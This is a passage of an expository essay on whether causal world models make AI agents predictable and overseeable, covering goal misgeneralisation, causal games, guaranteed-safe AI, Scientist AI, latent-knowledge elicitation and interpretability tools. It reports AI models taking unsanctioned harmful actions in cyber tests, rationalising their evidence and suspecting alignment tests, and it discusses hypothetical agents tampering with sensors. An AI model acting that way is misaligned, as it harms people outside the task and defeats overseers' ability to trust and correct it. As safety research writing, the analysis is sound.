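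Richens and colleagues themselves conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than adapting to new goals. Kori and Russo observe that even this literature often treats world models mainly as transition models.

The most serious objection is that information can be extracted from an agent that doesn't represent it in a usable form. An agent could meet the requirements for the fan by storing two rules, to switch bets at 5/7 when the fan may be off and at 5/9 when it may be on. A researcher can convert these numbers into the probabilities of a cold room, but the agent never has to. Richens and Everitt accurately call the policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, but the term doesn't specify whether the agent or a researcher does the conversion.

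Storing such rules soon becomes impractical, as with the table of answers for the house. Each yes-or-no variable has four local interventions (leave it alone, set it to yes, set it to no, or swap them), so 20 variables have 4²⁰ combinations, about a trillion, before any mixing. A causal model in which each variable has at most two direct causes needs no more than 80 probabilities. This efficiency is a good reason to expect an internal causal model, but it is not part of what the theorems prove.

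Richens and colleagues accept that their proof shows that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. They add that the network's internal activity must also encode the model, because the policy depends on that activity. But extracting the model requires giving the agent many different goals, and the activity during any one run might contain only what the current goal requires, so a researcher might not find the complete model in a single run.

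Even a causal graph that designers supply directly may make no difference to a world model's predictions. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compared five kinds of world model that received a causal graph with one that did not, over 1,240 training runs in three environments. Among comparable runs, models with more accurate graphs predicted better in unfamiliar conditions, with correlations as high as 0.59. But graph accuracy also correlated with how well the model that never received a graph predicted, by as much as 0.69, and the two groups did not differ significantly. Most likely, some datasets made both finding the graph and predicting the outcome difficult.

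### Why good predictors still fail what-if tests

The network trained on planetary orbits predicted them well but got the forces wrong. This does not contradict Richens and Everitt's theorem that capable agents must have causal models, because the network did not meet the theorem's premises. The theorem requires good decisions under every mixture of local interventions, and predicting undisturbed orbits is a test under only one set of conditions. Similarly, the constant model of the heated house has no regret while the thermostat is working but a lot when someone switches it off.

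The theorem about goals would not have ruled out the orbit network's failure even if its premises had held. It guarantees a world model that accurately predicts the next state, which is roughly what the orbit network had. An agent could have such a model and still know nothing about the force behind the motion.

Richens and Everitt's theorem implies a limit on what training can achieve. Suppose a system learns to diagnose a disease from a symptom, using records of both. The records alone usually can't establish whether the disease causes the symptom or the symptom causes the disease. A diagnostician that was robust to all shifts would reveal the direction of causation, so no training method can guarantee one from these records without further assumptions. Additional data can help, even without diagnoses. If the symptom becomes rarer on a ward where every patient has had a treatment that acts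 only on the disease, the disease must affect the symptom.

Richens and Everitt suggest that training across many environments gives agents an incentive to learn causal models, but note that the incentive is not enough if the data don't determine the model. They also expect agents robust to fewer kinds of shift to have learned less of the causal structure. An agent trained in houses with many different furnace settings might therefore learn the heat balance without learning anything about broken fans.

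### How far the theorems reach

The theorems address separable variables the least of the four conditions for understanding a mechanism, because they take the variables or the states as given. Richens and Everitt's theorem comes close to establishing modularity in behaviour. An agent that meets its premises responds correctly when any one variable changes and the other causal mechanisms stay the same. The pump and lamp examples show that the theorem about goals does not establish even this.

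As for organisation, Richens and Everitt's theorem guarantees that the agent has information about the whole causal graph upstream of its utility, but only at the level of detail of the chosen variables. If those variables are the thermostat setting and the indoor temperature, the agent need not know that a furnace has a burner and a fan. It also need not know about anything that never affects its utility, even if that thing is important to people.

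The fourth condition requires an agent to answer what-if questions correctly and to produce those answers from its variables and mechanisms. A robust agent's decisions imply correct answers to a wide range of these questions, including questions about combinations it never met in training. But researchers still have to look inside the network to establish the second part.

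## Whether a mechanistic world model makes an agent predictable

Suppose a heating agent has learned the heat balance T = O + H and must keep a house at 20 degrees. On a 5-degree day, someone leaves a window open and half of the furnace's warming escapes. Even though nobody has seen the agent deal with an open window, we can predict that it will supply 30 degrees of warming once it has information about the window, because 5 + 30/2 = 20. A controller that only follows the rule H = 20 − O would supply 15, and the house would settle at 12.5 degrees.

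The prediction depends on four premises:

1. The agent's world model is right about the effects of interventions, including this one.
2. The agent computes its actions from that model.
3. Its goal stays the same when circumstances change.
4. An observer can work out the same consequences as the agent.

If all four premises hold, an observer can predict the agent from the facts and its goal, without examining its internals or testing it in the new circumstances. A world model that meets the four conditions for understanding a mechanism supports the first premise, partly supports the second, and doesn't support the third. Its support for the second is only partial because the conditions concern a system's answers to what-if questions, and a system could answer correctly but act on some other basis.

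### A sensor that reads too high

Now close the window, and let the agent rely on an indoor sensor with reading S. In training the sensor was accurate, so S = T. Then a fault makes it read 5 degrees too high, so S = T + 5. It is 5 degrees outdoors, and with the furnace off the sensor shows 10. Three agents that behaved identically in training could respond as follows. ("Wants" means only that the agent chooses the actions that lead to that result according to its model.)

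| Agent | Heat supplied | Sensor reading | Indoor temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the house at 20 and knows about the fault | 15 | 25 | 20 |
| Wants the sensor to read 20 | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Wants the house at 20 but doesn't know that the reading and the temperature can differ | 10 | 20 | 15 |

The agent that wants a reading of 20 may understand the sensor perfectly, while the uninformed agent has the right goal but a wrong model. Both supply the same heat no matter how large the fault is, so an observer who watches only the furnace cannot tell them apart.

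Letting the agents adjust the sensor would tell them apart. Suppose the sensor has a dial that shifts its reading, heating costs money, and someone explains the fault and the dial to every agent. The agent that wants a reading of 20 turns the dial up by 10 degrees and leaves the furnace off, so the house stays at 5. The agent that didn't know about the fault now supplies 15 degrees of heat. The test needs the explanation because, without it, this agent might find by trial and error that turning the dial raises the reading, mistake the dial for a heater, and also leave the house at 5.

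Learning about the dial made one agent's behaviour better and the other's worse. The agent whose goal is a reading of 20 at least kept the house at 15 before it learned about the dial. If its world model also captured how heat spreads, it could get that reading by putting a lamp next to the sensor, even if the dial were glued in place. Better mechanistic knowledge gives an agent more ways to achieve its goal, even if nobody intended that goal.

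Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a similar example, an AI weather reporter whose wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". If training rewarded correct answers about the weather, a capable reporter that knows about the fault will ignore the gauge and estimate the wind from its other measurements. If training rewarded agreement with the gauge, it will keep reporting no wind. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals, U and Ũ, if the same policies are best for both under every training condition σ:

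argmax_π E_σ[U | π] = argmax_π E_σ[Ũ | π]

They prove that if a training method could produce any agent that does well under such conditions, it may produce one that competently pursues the wrong goal elsewhere, which is known as goal misgeneralisation. The result follows almost directly from the definitions and shows only that this outcome is possible. A learner's inductive bias could make it rare or common. Still, the result points to a limit of Richens and Everitt's theorem that robust agents must learn causal models. The theorem takes the agent's utility as given, and an agent could have an excellent causal model but use it for a different goal from the one its designers intended.

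### Causal influence diagrams and causal games

Causal influence diagrams, which Tom Everitt and colleagues used in 2021 to analyse the incentives of AI systems, make the agents' goals explicit. Such a diagram is a causal graph with three kinds of node: chance variables, decisions and utilities. An arrow into a decision stands for information that the agent has when it decides. The decision has no equation of its own until the agent chooses a policy. The heating agents share the graph

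O → T ← H, T → S

in which H is the decision. The only difference is where the utility is attached. It depends on T for an agent that wants a warm house and on S for an agent that wants a certain reading. Kori and Russo draw causal world models in the same way, with the utility as a separate node, so two agents can agree about every mechanism and still have different goals.

An ordinary influence diagram does not represent how an agent would respond to a changed rule. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, therefore give each variable a second node for the rule that produces it. For a decision, that rule is the agent's policy. They call the result a mechanised game. In a system without agents, one rule can usually change while the others stay the same. But an agent chooses its policy based on the other rules, so arrows run from those rules to the policy.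 These arrows show where modularity fails, as it does when the heating agent learns about the window and changes its policy from H = 20 − O to H = 40 − 2O.

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this response to define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The ground is icy, and a quarter of the time the mouse slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so a mouse that goes right finds it 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If the cheese is instead on the left 90% of the time and the mouse learns this, it should go left.

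By this definition, a finished thermostat is not an agent, because it would keep switching the heater on even if someone rewired the heater to cool the house. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the house, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues make the same point about most policies learned from rewards, because they usually stay fixed after training. An observer who treats a fixed policy as an agent will wrongly expect it to adapt to an open window.

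The framework also provides a test of whether an agent values a variable for itself or only as a means. The tester cuts the variable's effects on everything downstream, makes sure the agent knows, and checks whether the agent still responds to changes in what determines the variable. For example, the tester could fix the sensor's reading at 20 whatever the temperature, tell the agents that it is 5 degrees outdoors, and open the window. An agent that wants a warm house will double its heating from 15 to 30. An agent that wants a reading of 20 will leave the furnace off, because heating no longer affects the reading.

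An agent's behaviour also depends on when it learns of a change. Hammond and colleagues distinguish interventions made before agents choose their policies from interventions made afterwards, to which the agents cannot adapt. Even an agent that wants a warm house will supply 10 degrees if the sensor fails after the agent has chosen its policy and nothing alerts it to the fault.

These diagrams predict what a rational agent would do, but they do not establish that a given system is rational. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) notes that the arrows into an agent's policy reflect assumptions about its rationality. Kenton and colleagues prove that experiments can recover the correct diagram, but their proof assumes that agents choose the best policy after every change of rule, and so assumes much of what the argument for predictability needs to show.

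When several agents interact, more than one prediction may be possible even if they are all perfectly rational. If two robots meet in a corridor, they can pass by both keeping left or both keeping right. In either case each robot's policy is the best response to the other's, so both outcomes are Nash equilibria. The robots' goals and the layout of the corridor don't determine which side they choose. Hammond and colleagues handle this by asking what would be true in every equilibrium.

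### What an observer can work out

An observer who does not know whether the agent's model is right could try to infer the model from the agent's past behaviour. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much can be inferred this way. They assume that the agent acts on a world model, that the observer can see the agent's utility, and that the model is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of the agent's own decisions in the training environment.

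Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. In the training environment, 40% of patients do well with A and 60% with B. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone healthy blood pressure. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on all the training data but disagree about these patients:

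| Patients who do well | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model will choose B and an AI with the second will choose A. An observer could not tell from an AI's earlier behaviour which model it has.

The models' predictions can differ because only 40% of the patients in training had healthy blood pressure, and the data don't show how the other 60% would do if a drug changed theirs. An observer can rule out a treatment only if its best case is worse than the other treatment's worst case. In training, 40% of the patients on B had healthy blood pressure and did well, so B's worst case is 40%. For A the figure was 20%, so its best case is 80%, if the other 60% all did well too, and the observer can't rule it out. But suppose that 90% of patients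 already had healthy blood pressure, and that B worked for 80% of them and A for 30%. B's worst case would then be 72% and A's best case 37%, so the observer could be sure that the AI would not choose A. In general, an agent's behaviour is a better guide to what it will do under new conditions if those conditions were already common in training.

The first premise is useful because many wrong models fit the training data, but all models that are right about the second drug agree on which treatment is better. An observer who knows the true effects can therefore predict any agent with a correct model and a known goal. The agent's model doesn't strictly have to be correct, because understanding it also helps to predict the agent, as Friedl and colleagues point out. Anyone who knows that a heating agent takes the sensor's reading at face value can predict its mistake. But if the model is wrong,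 the observer has to study the agent, for example by extracting its model from its choices under many different shifts, whereas a correct model can be learned by studying the world.

The fourth premise becomes harder to meet as agents improve. For example, an agent that wants a sensor reading of 20 might put a lamp next to the sensor. An observer who has never thought of doing that will expect the agent to use the furnace, and so will predict the reading correctly but get the action and the temperature of the house wrong.

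### Goals that generalise wrongly

The third premise has failed in experiments, at least as designers would understand it. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts that when the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still avoided obstacles competently but ran past the coin to the end of the level. Other agents learned to open chests with keys in an environment with twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, they collected all the keys, although only half were useful.

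The agents' goals may not have changed between training and testing. "Reach the end of the level" fitted the training levels as well as "get the coin" did, just as "make the sensor read 20" fitted the training of the heating agents. The researchers' description of the goal failed, so an observer who relied on it would have made the wrong prediction.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied whether an observer could know an agent's actual goal in advance. They used 108 agents that learned to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a small maze. Most of the agents trained on one object and then on another. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 pairs from a set of 24, and recorded which object it reached first. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that never appeared in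 training.

The agents had only ever received rewards for a single goal object, so they might have chosen erratically. To test this, Brown and Young gave each object a score s for each agent and assumed that

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If A scores one point more than B, and B one point more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice for about 90% of the remaining pairs. So the preferences were largely coherent, although training had not required them to be.

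The agents' preferences also depended on their training history in regular ways. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and agents remained attracted to features of their first goal after training on the second. When the two goals shared a feature, reversing the order of training could significantly change the final preferences. A simple model of how preferences develop predicted them well from the training history alone, including for kinds of training sequence not used to fit it. The agents were small networks in mazes, and fitting the model took data from many similar agents. The results still suggest that an unintended goal can be stable enough to support predictions, if someone measures it instead of assuming it matches the intended one.

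### Knowing the facts and acting on them

Two investigations in 2026 are relevant to the second premise, that an agent acts on what its model implies. Both studied cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic's Claude models took harmful actions against real people or organisations outside the tests. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards.

In the test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In its written reasoning during the most serious run, the model treated the person it targeted as part of the simulation. If this had been an ordinary mistake, correcting it should have changed what the model did. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, checked this by replaying the run in a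 simulated environment. Just before the key step, they added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the target was a real person unrelated to the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

With about four such additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the action would be harmful and out of scope. But when it continued the task, it took the action in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to take the action, the model still took it in 3 of 25 samples. The instruction affected its behaviour far more than the facts about its target did. Six of the seven models compared often took actions that they answered, when asked, would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the wording of the question.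 When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, they found clear evidence of the gap in three models.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported on four other incidents, in which the models were told they had no internet access but a configuration error had connected them. Replays of one of these incidents, which also involved Mythos 5, had a similar result. With clearer evidence that its surroundings were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw each piece of evidence in isolation were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The model could therefore interpret the evidence correctly, but often did not while pursuing the task.

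Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour fit the argument for predictability better. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, without checking, that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised, it went ahead much less often.

An observer of Mythos 5, like an observer of the two heating agents that supply 10 degrees, cannot tell from a harmful action alone whether the model was wrong about the facts or gave little weight to the harm. Supplying the facts can help distinguish these explanations, and the replays count against simple ignorance. The model may have valued completing its task much more than avoiding harm, which fits cases Anthropic found in which Mythos 5 responded to signs of a real system by reasoning that its next step would work either way. Alternatively, its answers and actions may come from partly separate processes.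 Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have generalised less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, though they had no access to the training details.

They also found signs of what they call motivated reasoning. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument about whether the target was a real person, and all 15 supported the conclusion that the person was simulated, which would have allowed the task to continue. The argument for predictability treats an agent's model and its goal as separate inputs to its decisions. If the goal distorts how the agent reads the evidence, an observer who knows the facts and the goal also has to know how the distortion works to predict what the agent will do.

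Asking the model does not solve this problem, because its answers about harm did not match its actions and its written reasoning was not a reliable record of what it believed. Anthropic first concluded from that reasoning that the models attacked because they believed their targets were simulated, but later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to find out how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 attempted the final harmful step in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while the other six did so in 8% or fewer. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it wrote in its reasoning that the results it was seeing were fabricated. When models stopped, some mostly reasoned that going further would be harmful or out of scope, while Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5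 mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 never attempted the final step, but a more capable successor might, just as the heating agent whose goal was a reading of 20 kept the house at 15 only until it learned about the dial.

Anthropic's newer models attempted the final step in at most 1% of runs. They were also much more likely to suspect they were in an alignment test, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. A model that recognises the test would act the same way whether its goal was to avoid harm or to avoid harm only when someone is testing for it, so these results cannot show which goal a newer model has.

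## Whether a mechanistic world model makes an agent easier to oversee

An observer predicting the heating agent's behavior from outside has to assume that the agent acts on what its world model implies. An overseer who can query a world model directly does not need that assumption. Before the agent changes the furnace setting, the overseer uses the model to predict the effects, and blocks the change if the model predicts that the pipes will burst. The forecast for a given setting does not depend on the agent's goal.

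Posner and colleagues expect a model organised by mechanisms to be easier to interpret and to adapt one part at a time. They cite the vision scientist David Marr, who argued that a large computation is easier to debug and improve if its modules are as independent as the task allows. They have no complete system to test this on, so the evidence comes from partial systems and from ordinary neural networks.

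### Checking a plan before it runs

*AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent proposing to deploy a software patch. A separate model forecasts the consequences, and the surrounding software compares the forecast with safety thresholds before allowing the deployment.

The replays of the UK AI Security Institute's incident suggest that such a check could help. Mythos 5 was given a few facts about its target and still took a step that it usually called harmful when asked. An overseer who asked first and acted on the answer would have stopped many of those steps, although the answers depended on how the question was worded. Nobody had organised Mythos 5 by mechanisms, so the benefit here would come from asking the question rather than from a mechanistic world model.

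Mechanisms should matter more when a plan is unlike anything in the records, because there are no similar past cases to base a forecast on. Even then, the check covers only what the model has variables for. If the agent proposes to save gas by sealing every vent in the house, the equations H = 20 − O and T = O + H would not reveal the danger of carbon monoxide, because neither equation includes it.

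### Finding and repairing one error

On a 5-degree day with a window open, the two-equation model predicts that the furnace will supply 15 degrees of heat and the house will reach 20. The furnace does supply 15, but the house reaches only 12.5. Since the heat forecast was right, the fault is in the heat balance. An engineer can replace T = O + H with T = O + H/2 and leave the controller's equation unchanged. If no one had measured the heat, the engineer would know from the thermometer that the model was off by 7.5 degrees, but not which equation was wrong.

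A learned model may also contain errors that cancel. For example, it might double the furnace's true output and then halve the heat in its heat balance, so its temperature forecasts are correct. If an engineer removes only the halving, the model will predict 5 + 30 = 35 degrees when the house is at 5 + 15 = 20. Even after a correct repair, an agent that plans with the new heat balance will change its furnace settings on every cold day, so the overseer has to check its plans again.

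Researchers have found the causes of some errors in large language models without mapping the models' mechanisms. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) investigated this with a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. In one case, the text suggested that the model had fixed on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. One possible cause was the word "vodka" in the prompt, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne". The investigation led them to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the responses, so there was no single mechanism to repair.

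Changing one thing inside a large model is less reliable. When Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", researchers translated its internal activity into text, edited the text to refer to a mouse, converted the edit back into internal activity and added it to the model's own. This succeeded about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Edits to Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board worked much better, but it is a small network and its researchers knew exactly which variables to look for.

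### A safety proof relative to a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a family of designs with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not. The AI system can remain a black box because the guarantee depends on these three components.

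A verifier needs a world model because most harms are consequences of an agent's outputs rather than the outputs themselves. Without one, it can prove that a controller never requests more than 30 degrees of warming, but not that the house never freezes. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide. A trained black-box simulator is near the bottom. Above it, in ascending order, are learned causal models that people can test against known science, causal models that human experts have fully audited, and models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law.

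They acknowledge that auditing may conflict with accuracy, especially where people are involved, since an accurate model of human behaviour would be too complex to read. They propose giving the model a set of possible behaviours, without saying which will occur, and requiring safety under all of them. For example, suppose the residents may open a window at any time, so that between half and all of the heat stays in. It is 5 degrees outdoors, and the specification requires between 12 and 24 degrees indoors. Any setting that adds 14 to 19 degrees with the window closed passes, since 5 + 14/2 = 12 and 5 + 19 = 24. If the minimum is raised to 16 degrees, no setting passes, because staying warm enough with the window open takes at least 22 degrees of heating, while staying within 24 with it closed allows at most 19. This simple model of the residents is easy to audit, but it may lead the verifier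 to reject every plan.

An obvious objection is that the world is too complex to model well enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that it proves safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.001, this is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000, so long plans need an extremely accurate model. They also reply that an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. This is a good argument that such a model could exist, but it might be impossible to audit. Finally, they reply that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. Explicit assumptions are easier to challenge, but someone still has to notice omissions such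 as the missing carbon monoxide.

Writing the specification is a separate problem. A rule against collisions is fairly easy to formalise, but a rule against harmful advice would need a definition of harm and a detailed model of the advice's effects. Any measurable proxy for harm may stop tracking it once a capable system optimises against the proxy.

Engineers already use parts of this approach. They have written world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, and have translated simple programs between languages with proofs that the two versions are equivalent. Dalrymple and colleagues' examples of household robots and medical diagnosis only outline what a specification and a world model would have to contain.

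### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes separating explaining the world from acting in it. Its Scientist AI has a world model that generates causal theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. The Scientist AI has no goals in the world. People could use it for research, or as a guardrail that estimates the probability that another system's proposed action would cause harm.

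The Scientist AI keeps every plausible theory and weights each by how well it fits the data and how short it is. Each extra bit of length halves a theory's initial weight. The thermostat's records fit both a constant, T = 20, and the true heat balance, T = O + H. If these are the only candidates and the heat balance takes three more bits to write down, the constant gets a weight of 8/9 and the heat balance 1/9. If an agent proposes to switch the furnace off on a −10-degree night, the constant predicts no harm and the heat balance predicts frozen pipes. The estimated risk is about 11%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit blocks the action, whereas a system that kept only the best-scoring theory would allow it.

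This is an advantage over a single learned model, because it protects the house before anyone has done the experiment that would decide between the theories. But the protection depends on the language the system writes its theories in. If the true equation took ten more bits instead of three, its weight would be 1 in 1,025 and the guardrail would allow the action. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of language an important question and say it remains open whether the Bayesian approach is neutral enough between theories.

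The answers can be hard to check even when the theories are readable. The rules of Go fit on one page, yet playing Go well takes a large neural network. The inference machine would likewise be a large network, trained partly on simulations from the world model, and it could introduce errors that are not in the theories. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have tried the relevant methods only on short theories in particular domains and have not shown that the methods scale.

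Another objection is that a powerful predictor might become an agent, for instance by giving forecasts that bring about the events it forecasts. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) address this in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They require that training never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such predictors are rare at the start of training and that nothing in training favours them, and they prove that on these assumptions the chance of ending up with one is small.

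If a harmful scheme needed 20 underestimates, each with an independent one in ten chance of arising by accident, all 20 would occur together with probability 10⁻²⁰. A single flaw that lowered all 20 estimates at once could be far more likely, so the theorem depends heavily on its assumption about rarity. It also measures safety against the best predictions that the data support. If the data contain nothing about carbon monoxide, the ideal predictor will approve the sealed vents too. The theorem does not cover misuse or honest mistakes.

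The 2026 paper is theoretical. It lists requirements for converting raw text into suitable training statements, which is an essential step, but gives no finished algorithm for doing so. The case for Scientist AI as a working guardrail therefore still rests on argument and small-scale components.

### Whether the model reports what it knows

Both proposals assume that people can ask a model a question and get its real answer. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a rule against giving advice that the system "believes" to be harmful requires a way to extract its beliefs. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu, illustrates the difficulty with an AI that guards a diamond. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the AI may be able to tell that the diamond is gone while the people watching the screen cannot.

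The house's indoor sensor raises the same problem. Suppose a world model accurately tracks both the indoor temperature T and the sensor's reading S. People train a second network, the reporter, to answer the question "Is the house at 20 degrees?" from the model's internal activity, and they check its answers against the sensor. One possible reporter answers from T. Another answers from S, as a person looking at the sensor would. While the sensor works, the two always give the same answers and get the same marks. If the sensor then reads 5 degrees too high, it shows 20 when the house is at 15, so the first reporter answers no and the second answers yes. Friedl and colleagues' result on ambiguous training implies that better optimisation on the same questions cannot guarantee that training produces the first reporter.

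The model's variables may also have no counterpart in human language. It might predict the house's behaviour from one quantity that combines air temperature, humidity and the heat stored in the walls. The operator has no word for that quantity to use in a question, and to get an answer about temperature, someone has to translate it correctly. Williams and colleagues connect this with an old philosophical question about what makes a representation stand for cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. If an internal signal always matched both T and S in training, its history alone does not determine which of them it represents.

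Identifiability results help with part of this. The strongest recover each hidden variable up to order and scale, so T and S would have separate but unlabelled coordinates. An engineer could then tell which is which from a single day when the sensor is faulty and a trusted thermometer is available. Without separate coordinates, the engineer would need many such days to train a reporter. But the theorems require data in which T and S vary separately, and the problem arose because they never did in training. Results that recover the variables only up to a rotation help less, since no single coordinate is then the temperature. Someone has to find the right combination of coordinates from labelled examples, and labels that come from the sensor can again lead to S. For some questions about a very capable system's plans, there may be no trusted way to check the answer.

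Bengio and colleagues try to avoid the second reporter by changing the training data. Their system would record most text as something someone said, and would reserve plain factual statements for measurements, proofs and hypotheses. "The sensor shows 20" and "the house is at 20" would be different statements, and the overseer would ask about the second. This removes one reason for the system to imitate human opinion. However, the system still has to learn what the plain statement means, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that wording alone cannot determine that meaning.

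A fluent translation can also be entirely wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard statistics found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis had not corrected for the number of comparisons. Interpretability methods can similarly produce plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained connections. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating each explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against specific alternative explanations. For the reporter, the obvious alternative to test is that it reads the sensor.

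### Whether explanations help people predict a system

An explanation is useful to an overseer if it improves predictions about cases the overseer has not seen. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants saw a simple model's price estimates for flats in New York. The model used either two features or eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden. Participants who saw the formula of the two-feature model were better at predicting its estimates. But participants who could see a formula were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to attend to.

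So an overseer can learn to predict a system and still become worse at catching its errors. These formulas were about as transparent as a model can be, which suggests that readable mechanisms are not enough for effective oversight.

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal (2020) showed participants a case and a model's output, then altered the case and asked them to predict the new output. Only one of the five explanation methods they tested clearly helped participants do this. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help them.

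Language models' own explanations have a similar weakness. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, a reader will expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2023) tested such inferences in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* and found that they were often wrong, and that inferences from more plausible explanations were no more accurate. All three studies show that finding out how well people would do with a mechanistic world model requires an experiment in which they predict outcomes, with a separate count of the mistakes they catch. The studies do not answer that question themselves, because their models were far weaker than those of 2026 and none was organised by mechanisms.

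### Overseeing a system without a complete account of it

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to break networks down into understandable components and describe how those components interact. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Fully explaining a network's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text was proving tractable. Anthropic already bases monitors on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The work is also somewhat urgent because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

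The translation tool from the Russian case shows both the promise and the limits. It consists of two networks, each starting as a copy of the model under study. One turns a pattern of internal activity h into text, and the other turns the text back into a pattern ĥ. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible, and the score is

1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

where h̄ is the average pattern and E stands for an average over many patterns. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reached 0.6 to 0.8, so the text leaves out a fifth to two fifths of the variation.

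That score doesn't require the text to be true, or even readable. The two networks could in principle develop a private code, which the researchers prevented by first training both on ordinary summaries and then penalising drift. The texts still contain false details, such as the name of a king whom the passage never mentions, though their general themes are usually right. The tool's most useful finding was that Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was in a test without saying so. Nobody can observe such a belief directly, so the researchers checked that signs of it were more common in tests than in real use and became rarer when the tests were more realistic. AI agents that used the tool to investigate a deliberately misaligned model were also better at finding the cause than agents with other tools. Such a tool can evidently help investigators generate hypotheses long before it is reliable enough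 to rule out a problem.

Other tools try to read the variables themselves. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report a preliminary result, an improved method for reading the intermediate quantities in a model's reasoning.

Some researchers think that the retreat from complete accounts is premature. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and that only 2 to 4% remain unexplained. The figures are preliminary and depend on what counts as one job. If they hold up, they would support the view that a model's variables can be separated. But to predict a model's decision in an unfamiliar case, an overseer would also need to know how billions of connections produce that decision, which is much more than knowing what each neuron responds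 to.

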